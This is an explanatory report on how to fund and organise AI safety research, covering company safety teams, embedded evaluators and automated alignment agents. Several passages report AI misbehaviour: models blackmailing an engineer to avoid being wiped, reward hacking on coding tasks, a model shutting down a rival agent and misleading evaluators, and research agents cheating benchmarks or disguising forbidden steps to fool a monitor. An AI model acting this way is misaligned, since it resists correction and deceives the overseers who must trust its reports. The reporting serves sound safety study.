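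Mehta met the same pressure at Coordinal. He and Thibodeau joined a startup accelerator in September 2025 and began developing products for overseeing AI agents, which they thought would sell. Mehta says everyone in the accelerator's safety group learned that getting strong funding meant giving up much of the safety aim. Investors would mostly back security software that sits between a business and the AI models it uses. Businesses need this software, and some of it makes AI safer, but a founder who wants to study how trained models generalise would have to give up that research to sell it.

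Legal structure gives some protection. Coefficient Giving will consider for-profits only if they are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. It also warns founders that the impact they care about won't necessarily rise with revenue. Conjecture's critics suggested a stronger rule, under which voting control passes to an independent board once a company's valuation crosses a set threshold, while investors keep their financial stake. Such a rule is much easier to agree on before the company takes its first investment.

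A funder choosing between a grant and an investment could ask the founders for two versions of their research plan for the next two years, one that assumes paying customers and one that assumes none. If the plans are nearly the same, an investment will probably do little harm and may let the team grow faster than a grant would. If the research questions that make the project worth funding appear only in the plan without customers, the team needs a grant large enough to operate without revenue from customers.

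## Expanding safety teams inside frontier developers

A safety team inside a frontier developer does not have to look for customers, because its employer can use a good result in the next model. The developer still has to decide how large the team should be.

### From a failure to a released model

Much of the work follows one sequence. Anthropic describes versions of it in two places. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* is a plan for aligning systems about as capable as human experts, and Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report on a case where the company used such a process. Put together, the steps are roughly these:

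1. Find a failure. Staff test the model for misbehaviour while it is still in training, and watch for more after its release.
2. Reproduce it. Researchers write scenarios that bring out the behaviour often enough to study.
3. Measure it. The scenarios become a fixed test that the developer runs on each new model.
4. Change the training. Researchers look for the likely cause, such as a badly designed reward or a gap in the data. They then go back to an earlier point in training and try again.
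5. Check for side effects. The new version has to pass tests that nobody had in mind when designing the change.
6. Ship it and keep watching. Engineers put the change into a full-scale training run, and any new warning sign starts the process again.

In an early example, partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 got credit on coding tasks by cheating. Anthropic adjusted the later stages of training, which partly fixed the problem.

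Measuring alignment is hard because a model may recognise the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how they are being evaluated. The models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved well only when watched. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so OpenAI could use the test to compare models, but not to predict exactly how often one would misbehave.

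Repeating this process also makes the tests less reliable, because each time a developer retrains a model until it passes, the developer may be selecting for a model that is good at passing. Anthropic thinks a developer with many different, well-built tests might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm. With only two or three kinds of test, a handful of rounds could let a dangerous model through.

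Researchers and implementation engineers divide the work, although many people do some of both. Researchers propose causes, design experiments to distinguish between them and decide which tests to keep out of training. Engineers build the simulated tasks on which a model is trained with rewards and the software that generates training data. They also fit each change into the full training run and maintain the monitoring.

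Universities can train the researchers but rarely the engineers, who need to know how one company's private training system behaves and what breaks when somebody changes it. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other organisations may find that undocumented details matter, or that their models respond differently. Learning to fine-tune an open-weight model is useful preparation, but students have no way to practise on a production run.

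Newcomers can do more of the work on methods. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) presents a related technique, developed while the two lead researchers were on Anthropic's fellowship programme with staff as advisers. The team trained models on documents discussing how the model should behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models given the same alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on the documents. The team published its code, so outsiders can test the idea on other models.

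### Training Claude not to blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues worked on a failure that Anthropic had found in models from several companies. In a fictional scenario, an AI agent reads company emails and learns that the engineer about to wipe it is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the wipe.

The researchers considered whether the safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, whether other training had encouraged it, or whether the safety training had left a gap. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. In unfamiliar situations, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned about AI characters from ordinary text, including science fiction. As one sign of this, Claude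 Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

They then tried several sets of training data on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

| Training data added | Approximate size | Misbehaviour |
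|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person facing a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Showing the model thousands of examples of good behaviour had little effect, but examples that also gave good reasons worked much better. The last row is the most surprising, because in those conversations a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. That set worked as well as one 28 times its size that closely resembled the test, and it produced a better score on a broader, older set of alignment checks.

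Most of the benefit came from having Claude reread each answer in the advice data alongside the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and rewrite the answer to fit. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour stayed at 19%. To establish this, someone had to generate the data, remove one step at a time, train a model on each version and compare the results. A larger team can easily divide up this kind of painstaking engineering.

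In separate experiments, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers found in a smaller model that this kind of improvement survived later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks for rewards.

Training directly on scenarios that resembled the test was risky because it improved the test score without improving results on separate audits, which mainly made the problem harder to see. Anthropic used this approach for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. Opus 4.5 scored zero on the original scenarios, but Kutasov and colleagues do not treat that as a guarantee of safety, because there may be dangerous situations that nobody has thought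 to test.

Jack Lindsey, a colleague, gave a less optimistic account seven months later. The December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for Anthropic's interpretability team, reported that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that carefully chosen training can carry over to some very different tests, while Lindsey described what usually happens. Later evidence gives more support to Lindsey. Anthropic has applied the newer methods to every production model since Opus 4.5, yet in its August 2026 risk report it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, Claude Mythos 5 shut down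 a rival agent in one experiment and misled evaluators about the quality of its work. Anthropic had designed these conditions to provoke bad behaviour, and the results might have been worse without the newer training. Even so, a team that fixes each failure it finds may keep finding new ones.

### How many people work on safety

Arb Research estimates that safety staff made up less than 5% of all staff at Anthropic in 2025, less than 3% at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, less than 2% at Meta and less than 1% at xAI. The newer Glass.ai estimate works out at about 3.4% across Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI together, which is consistent with Arb's figures.

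Anthropic has since shown how quickly a developer can shift staff to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in a November 2026 essay that the company would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

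Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic early in the year. If that count was about right, the transfers would more than double it, although some of the people transferred will work on security instead of alignment. In the supervision model, a group of 119 growing by 45% a year would add only 54 people in the first year.

A developer can beat that rate because it already employs the people it needs. The first group came mainly from the teams responsible for pre-training (the main training run), reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models). They already know private systems that an outside recruit would spend months learning. Some of the people now moving are senior technical leaders, so the company is adding supervisors as well as people for them to supervise. Transfers may also avoid the internal headcount rules that MATS's interviewers heard about at some larger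 organisations.

No outside organisation can grow like this, but the added staff will help more with some problems than others. A hundred good engineers can fix security holes and build training data for a dozen known failures at once. They will be less help in explaining why alignment training carries over in one case and not in another, since someone who manages pre-training well may have little research taste in alignment. Management can also move them back to their old work when the next model falls behind schedule.

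### Commercial pressure and the teams OpenAI closed

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known case of a developer setting up a safety team and later dissolving it. In July 2023 the company created the team to work out within four years how to align systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

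OpenAI said it was spreading the team's members across its research groups to integrate safety more deeply into its work. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had come second to new products.

There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's arrangement because, as the blackmail work shows, fixing a failure requires close contact with the people who train the model. But if safety researchers all sit in groups with products to finish, nobody has the job of solving a problem that may take four years. Arb Research found in 2025 that OpenAI had several safety teams and planned another on misalignment, but had no named successor to Superalignment.

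The promise was also weaker than it sounded, because a fifth of the computing power secured by mid-2023 becomes a small share of the total as the company grows, even if the company delivers all of it. A team negotiating for resources would do better to ask for a share of each year's computing power and the right to publish how much it received.

In February 2026 OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team and called the change routine reorganisation. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist, and the other members moved to other work. The team was small and mainly helped staff and the public understand the company's mission, so its closure is weaker evidence about technical safety than the end of Superalignment.

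David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years, during which he oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. In his resignation essay, quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wanted developers to work more like nuclear plants, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

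Achiam, replying in a personal capacity, called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct". He said that practices good enough for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. Achiam is a senior employee who stayed, and his agreement with one who resigned makes the complaint hard to attribute to a personal grievance.

Anthropic has lost safety staff over similar worries. Joe Benton left one of its safety teams in September 2026. According to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*, he wrote that many of his former colleagues want to do what is right for the world but feel that their companies are caught in a race. As they see it, the companies can either stop and let less careful rivals take their place, or carry on and risk contributing to enormous harm.

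Neither the safety staff who resign nor those who stay are a representative sample. The delay to Anthropic's next model is some evidence that safety concerns can prevail inside a developer, since leading American companies are often only a few months apart and a delay risks losing ground. Pressure against such delays is likely to grow. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development amid fears* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that each new capability can help justify a higher share price.

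### Has in-house research become too narrow?

Resolution's founders said they stayed independent partly because in-house research had narrowed to a few mostly empirical approaches. Two of the best-known interpretability teams have since provided evidence of this narrowing. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team tried to reverse-engineer whole models before moving to the proxy tasks that Nanda described. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team's main aim used to be a full understanding of how neural networks work. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within six to 18 months.

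Lindsey's reasons are good. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers may catch less by reading what a model writes and will have to inspect its internal activity. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why. The team still does some basic science, but these two tasks are the kind of urgent demands that worried Resolution's founders.

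The main reply is that this is the right work to do. In *Putting up Bumpers*, Anthropic argues that theorists are unlikely to learn in time how to predict whether a particular attempt at alignment will succeed, so developers should concentrate on catching and correcting failures. Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, told Transformer in *No, alignment isn’t solved* that safeguards can improve step by step along with the models. If so, access matters more than variety, because outsiders can point out a failure but only the developer can rewind the training and try again.

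Safety researchers disagree about how much this can achieve. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research and FAR.AI, quit the field because he thought current strategies would be enough. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) told his colleagues at Anthropic that most current models are pretty well aligned but that he remained very worried about future ones. Robinson, who worries mostly about everyday harms, told a New York Times podcast that alignment is a scientific problem, not an engineering one, because nobody knows how to do it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz similarly accuses Amodei of assuming that good operations and moderate caution will be enough.

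Some critics add that well-paid employees of developers have a motive to believe that ordinary machine learning will solve alignment. That may be true, but theorists at nonprofits have a similar motive to believe in theoretical work, so motive is not a reason to favour either view.

Anthropic's plan provides a better reason to support other kinds of research. Anthropic acknowledges that its approach will probably start to fail with systems that reason much better than people, which may evade every test and may not respond to the usual training. It hopes that AI systems will be doing much of the safety research by then. If they are not, or if nobody can trust their results, the field will need the kind of outside research that OpenAI has funded as insurance. An outside funder therefore gets more for its money by supporting that research than by funding another version of the in-house teams'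 work.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

When a developer's own staff find the failures, fix them and report on the remaining risk, outsiders have little way of knowing how thorough the staff were. Under its current safety policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and aims to have outsiders review it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so readers still have to trust the company.

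In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises the review as questioning the method but agreeing with the result. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR thought Anthropic's report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and was not sure Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

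This reason for reassurance is uncomfortable because it weakens with each more capable model. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, and these made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

In September, Amodei proposed that frontier developers host permanent outside evaluators with access like an employee's, including desks, entry badges and company laptops. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

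Sam Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI. In November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, an independent research lab. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz calls this "at least some form of" embedded evaluation.

METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows how these rules work in practice. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints METR's account in German. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff examined internal data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed employees. They could freely publish their overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative, on the grounds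 that it could help other developers.

METR was allowed to reveal that Anthropic had removed material and to describe the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, but it still concluded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Under this arrangement, the public has to trust the evaluator instead of the company, which is an improvement provided that the evaluator is competent and independent enough to risk displeasing the company.

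Embedded evaluators also do not control what a company releases. Amodei wants legislation that would let regulators block commercial releases, and even internal training or use, where the risks are unacceptable. Until such a law exists, evaluators depend on managers, or on readers of their reports, to act on what they find.

A shortage of evaluators could limit the practice before the law does. METR had about 31 technical staff in the 2025 count, so the six at Anthropic equal nearly a fifth of that number. If all five developers in Arb's review wanted six each, they would need 30, almost as many as METR's entire technical staff. METR also has other work. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that METR has agreed to investigate four incidents in which Claude models attacked real organisations during security tests.

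Philanthropists have good reason to pay for more evaluators, because an evaluation organisation that depends on fees from the company it examines may hesitate to publish a damaging report, and one that sells research tools, as Goodfire does, may want that company as a customer. At the illustrative $400,000 per person, 30 evaluators would cost $12 million a year, less than 1% of what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026.

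## Paying for AI research labour instead of staff

The illustrative $400,000 a year that employs one evaluator would also buy about 18,000 hours of work from AI agents at $22 an hour, enough to run two of them continuously for a year. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that price from an experiment in which nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, including the models they trained. The agents worked on how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can supervise it. On one chat dataset, they closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers.

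AI agents change how much money a group can use. In the supervision model, a group that wants to spend more has to find junior researchers and research leads to supervise them. A group that buys AI research labour can double its spending within a week and stop just as quickly. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues on the same experiment, describes human researchers as the bottleneck in alignment because the field has far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. But someone still has to choose the agents' questions and catch the errors in their answers, and both jobs grow with the number of agents.

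### Failures that a benchmark can measure

The best evidence for agents comes from problems with an agreed test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) picked ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open-weight model (two to seven billion parameters) to misbehave less.

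After other agents surveyed the literature, each of the five agents chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, so that it could not change its reasoning afterwards. A monitoring model checked the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained its model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. All five agents could read the scores and reuse one another's code. The process ran for up to 48 hours.

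The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that rises from 40% to 70% on a benchmark has closed half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gaps closed. With two benchmarks, closing 50% of one gap and 2% of the other gives a geometric mean of 10%, although the ordinary average is 26%. An agent therefore gained little by improving on one benchmark and neglecting the rest. Chen and colleagues also threw out methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

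The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The variety of tests mattered, because agents that optimised a single benchmark did not find fixes that generalised.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

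The comparison favoured the agents. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. Still, a funder can choose to pay for 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues paid researchers $150 an hour and put an agent's model usage at about $4 an hour. Eight hours of a researcher's time therefore cost $1,200, while a full two-day search by five agents cost at most $960, excluding GPUs. For problems like these, many cheap attempts were worth more than one careful guess. Giving the agents a researcher's idea to start from did not help them.

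The agents explored a narrow range of methods. On sycophancy, 98% were versions of one technique favoured in the existing literature. Fifty copies of one model are therefore a poor substitute for 50 academic groups if the funder wants researchers who make different mistakes.

Chen and colleagues found that agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated the benchmark, or disguised a forbidden step so that the monitor would approve it. None of the winning methods came from cheating, but another model did the first search for cheating and might have missed agents that tried harder to hide it.

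In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the same ten failures. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive later training. They expect progress to slow on failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, because each attempt will take much longer to score.

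### Judging which research is worth doing

Most safety research has no such benchmark, so somebody has to judge which projects deserve the effort. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can make this judgement. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 safety research proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

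The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the researcher's favourite answer 60% of the time, narrowly better than the 50% expected by chance. The other models scored as low as 41%, and none did better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the researcher's choice 77% of the time.

Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, even though they were instructed not to.

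The human judgements are shaky too. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. In 17% of the disagreements one of them had misread the proposal, and in 23% they expected different experimental results. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and thought the models had too little chance to think as well. Since the answer counted as right is a researcher's opinion, a model that disagreed may sometimes have been correct.

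Even so, a funder should not let a model with this record choose projects. Suppose agents write 100 proposals, of which ten are good, and a judge classifies 60% of them correctly, whether good or bad. The judge will accept six good proposals and 36 bad ones, so 14% of the accepted proposals will be good, up from 10% of the original pile. A judge that is right 77% of the time would raise that to 27%. These figures are only illustrative, because the benchmark measures choices between pairs. Agents can produce proposals almost without limit, so relying on a weak judge can waste more money than it used to.

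### Why another test of taste favours the models

Two months later, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) reported a result much more favourable to AI models in *TasteVal*. They gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Each attempt could use one GPU for 40 hours. At least two of 24 recruited experts also tried each task with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt was the standard for judging the models.

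Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing AI models and human experts needed to reach the same score. If a model needed 20 GPU hours to match the final score an expert reached in 40, it was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, although with only eight tasks the plausible range runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The models' computing efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing used, has doubled only about every 15 months.

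The two tests can give conflicting results because "research taste" covers several skills. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) treats strategic taste, or choosing which problem to work on, as a separate skill. Baig and colleagues tested something close to that, while Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problem themselves and tested how efficiently a model could make progress on it.

The models in *TasteVal* could also run an experiment, see the score and try something else, while the models in *TASTE* had to judge a project that nobody had carried out. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half. With so few tasks, that could be chance, but a drop is what one would expect if models depend on a clear score.

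In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a major component that was new to the literature, nor did they find one among the experts' submissions. The models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from noise. Those experts first measured how much results varied from run to run, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A group that pays for agents could correct this by making them repeat every promising result before anyone reads it.

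*TasteVal* is the better guide for a funder once a problem has a trusted score, and *TASTE* is the better guide to whether agents can choose the problem. Finding out whether the models or the researchers have better strategic taste would require carrying out both proposals in many of the 92 pairs and comparing the results.

### Do proofs solve the checking problem?

Theorists may be able to work around AI agents' weak judgement. Agents could try thousands of approaches to a theorem, and a proof checker such as Lean would reject the false progress while taking almost no human time, even if an agent was trying to deceive. On this argument, automating theory is safer than automating experiments, where a misleading result can look exactly like a good one. The argument matters a great deal to Resolution, whose plan relies heavily on AI agents.

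The argument holds for the proof itself, but people still have to decide whether the theorem is about the right thing, as they do with machine-checked software. An agent might correctly prove that honesty wins every debate between two models with unlimited computing power, yet the theorem might not apply to any model that exists. Most disagreement in alignment theory is about definitions and assumptions, which a proof checker takes as given.

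*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why such mistakes could be dangerous. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. The plan could fail because an agent sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a solution and everyone knows it. The paper sets both aside and focuses on a third possibility, in which the research looks convincing but contains a critical error that nobody notices. People then deploy the next system because they wrongly believe it is safe.

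They argue that alignment research includes important "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear test, and that many of these are hard for people to supervise, so automated research will contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss. Using more agents as reviewers may not help much if they share the same blind spots. This is a reasonable worry, because Chen's agents tried only a narrow range of methods. Irving, who cowrote the paper, now leads Resolution, so the organisation with perhaps the largest bet on automated theory at least understands the objection.

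Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because he doubts that people can do the work alone. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he argues that alignment may need a lot of labour quickly, and that human researchers are slow and few. His essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposes that automated researchers start with empirical questions and put much of their effort into better ways to evaluate research, including methods that examine the output itself and methods that examine how an AI produced it. People could then use these methods to check work that is harder to judge.

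Carlsmith also warns that an agent may be scheming, meaning that it pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, and could then sabotage the evaluations that people rely on. Carlsmith adds that there may be too little time or computing power to carry out the plan.

The disagreement is about whether better evaluation of checkable work also helps with fuzzy work. Chen and colleagues have shown that the first half of Carlsmith's plan can succeed on narrow problems. There is no comparable result for the second half, and the results on *TASTE* are discouraging. A funder could now commission a test of whether agents can develop a way of reviewing research that reliably finds errors planted in conceptual arguments, including kinds of error they have not practised on. A positive result would make Carlsmith's position look stronger.

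### What five people can check in a week

A five-person team that costs $2 million a year would have about $38,500 a week for agents if a donor doubled its budget and required all the new money to go on model usage. If one result takes five agents two days, as in Chen's experiment, it costs $5,280 at $22 per agent-hour, so the team could buy about seven results a week.

Each person spends 20 hours a week checking results and the rest of the time choosing questions, writing and talking to other researchers. The team then has 100 hours a week for checking. If checking one result takes *h* hours, the team can check 100/*h* results a week. Checking becomes the limit when weekly spending exceeds $5,280 × 100/*h*.

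The values of *h* below are guesses, since there seem to be no published measurements of how long it takes to check a finished safety result. For an engineering-heavy problem, ten hours would let someone inspect the winning method's code and read the method and some of the test transcripts. In a mixed field such as interpretability, the checker would also have to design comparisons that could show the explanation is wrong. For a preparadigmatic problem, several people might spend most of a week deciding whether the result addresses the original question.

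| Type of problem | Hours to check one result | Results checked per week | Results the money can buy per week | Yearly model spending at which checking becomes the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering-heavy | 10 | 10 | 7 | $2.7 million |
| Mixed | 25 | 4 | 7 | $1.1 million |
| Preparadigmatic | 100 | 1 | 7 | $0.27 million |

The engineering team can use the whole $2 million, the interpretability team a little over half, and the theory team about a seventh. If a team spends more than it can use, the agents produce more results than it can check, and it has to ignore the extra results or accept them unchecked.

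Both of these teams would do better if the donor let them hire. With one full-time checker at $400,000 and $1.6 million for agents, the interpretability team could check between five and six results a week instead of four. The theory team would do best with three more people and $800,000 for agents, which would let it check about two results a week instead of one. Its checkers would have to be research leads, though, and the field is short of them. Even if proof-checking software saved 30 of the 100 hours, the theory team would still check fewer than 1.5 results a week.

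As agents get cheaper, a team reaches its checking limit at a lower level of spending. At half the price, the engineering team would reach it at $1.4 million a year and could not use the full $2 million without checking faster. To use more money, a group needs to make each result easier to check. It can have agents write up their methods before seeing the results, as Chen and colleagues did, and spend part of the model budget on repeating experiments and testing on data the agents have never seen. Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* draws on three case studies to argue for better tools for inspecting what agents did and judging whether the output is useful.

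Agents may also reduce the future supply of people who can check their work. If each lead in the supervision model replaces two of their three juniors with agents, and promotion and departure rates stay the same, the number of leads grows by 5% a year instead of 45%. A group with ten leads would save money at first, but after four years it would have about 12 leads instead of 44. A funder who pays for agents could ask the group to keep hiring juniors and have them check the agents' work, so they learn to recognise bad results.

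## Dividing a budget, staging it and noticing failure

Suppose a funder has $100 million to spend over four years on two projects. One is to develop a theory of how trained models generalise, which is preparadigmatic work. The other is to build a free public tool for testing models for dangerous capabilities, which is mostly engineering. The funder has to choose an organisational form for each, work out how many people the money will pay for, and decide what would justify spending more or stopping.

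### What a year of work costs

The midpoints of Marblestone and Gamick's ranges for a typical focused research organisation (FRO) are 20 people, $35 million and five years, which gives a first estimate of $350,000 per person-year, including computing and rent. At the extremes of those ranges, the cost per person-year runs from about $95,000 (30 people sharing $20 million for seven years) to nearly $1.7 million (ten people sharing $50 million for three years).

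Current salaries suggest that $350,000 is too low for AI safety. METR (2026) advertises technical jobs with base pay of $285,548 to $503,116. A salary in the middle of that range, about $394,000, exceeds what the FRO midpoint allows for all costs. Universities pay much less. Florida Atlantic University's *NIH Pay Scale* lists postdoctoral stipends of $63,480 to $77,076 for the 2026 fiscal year.

Computing is cheaper than people for most of this work. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) lists the median November price of an H100, a common AI chip, as $3.92 an hour on demand and $3.26 reserved. At the reserved price, one H100 costs about $28,600 a year.

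The evaluation tool also has to run commercial models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. An agent that reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 while attempting one task would cost $20. Agents often reread the same material, for which Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens. If 90% of the reading is repeated, the attempt would cost about $6. Five attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would cost $30,000 to $100,000 per model.

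| Item | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Salary in the FRO and independent teams | $300,000 | Assumption, near the bottom of METR's range |
| Benefits and payroll tax | 20% of salary | Assumption; METR matches retirement savings up to 8% of salary |
| Staff cost per person-year | $360,000 | The two rows above |
| Postdoc | $91,000 | Midpoint of the stipends, plus 30% for benefits (assumption) |
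| Part of a professor's time | $100,000 | Assumption |
| Overhead outside universities | 15% of staff cost | Assumption |
| University overhead | 50% of staff cost | Assumption |
| One H100 for a year | $28,600 | Reserved price for 8,760 hours |

With overhead, a person outside a university costs $414,000 a year before computing, close to the illustrative $400,000 of earlier examples.

### Dividing the $100 million

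The tool suits an FRO because engineers broadly agree on the method and, since the tool would be free, few customers would pay for it. The plan is to employ ten people in the first year and 20 in each of the next three, and to spend $1.5 million a year on computing, enough to test 15 to 50 models a year. The project costs $35 million, the same as the midpoint FRO, but funds 70 person-years instead of 100.

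The funder should first check that the tool doesn't already exist. METR runs its tests with Inspect, open-source software from the UK government, and has built its own system, Hawk, to run them in the cloud. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says Hawk is now open source too, so that others, including at least one government unit, can use it. An FRO would have to add something Inspect and Hawk lack, such as a maintained library of tests that gives comparable scores on every model. If Inspect's maintainers could do this with ten more engineers, a grant to them would be cheaper than a new organisation.

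For the theory, the funder supports 12 small groups: eight university groups and four independent startup-style teams. Each has one research lead, two junior researchers and four H100s. A university group costs about $540,000 a year and an independent team about $1.36 million. The independent team is expensive mainly because of salaries, but its lead works on the problem full time and doesn't need to publish to keep a job. Using both kinds makes it less likely that all 12 leads will make the same mistakes.

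| Item | People | Staff | Computing | Overhead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 theory groups for four years | 36 | $26.3m | $5.5m | $7.1m | $38.9m |
| Doubling four of them in years 3 and 4 | 12 more | $5.5m | $0.9m | $1.2m | $7.6m |
| Evaluation tool | 10, then 20 | $25.2m | $6.0m | $3.8m | $35.0m |
| Testing and assessing results | 2 | $2.9m | $1.2m | $0.4m | $4.5m |
| Reserve | – | – | – | – | $14.0m |
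| Total | | $59.9m | $13.6m | $12.5m | $100.0m |

The second row assumes that two university groups and two independent teams double in size.

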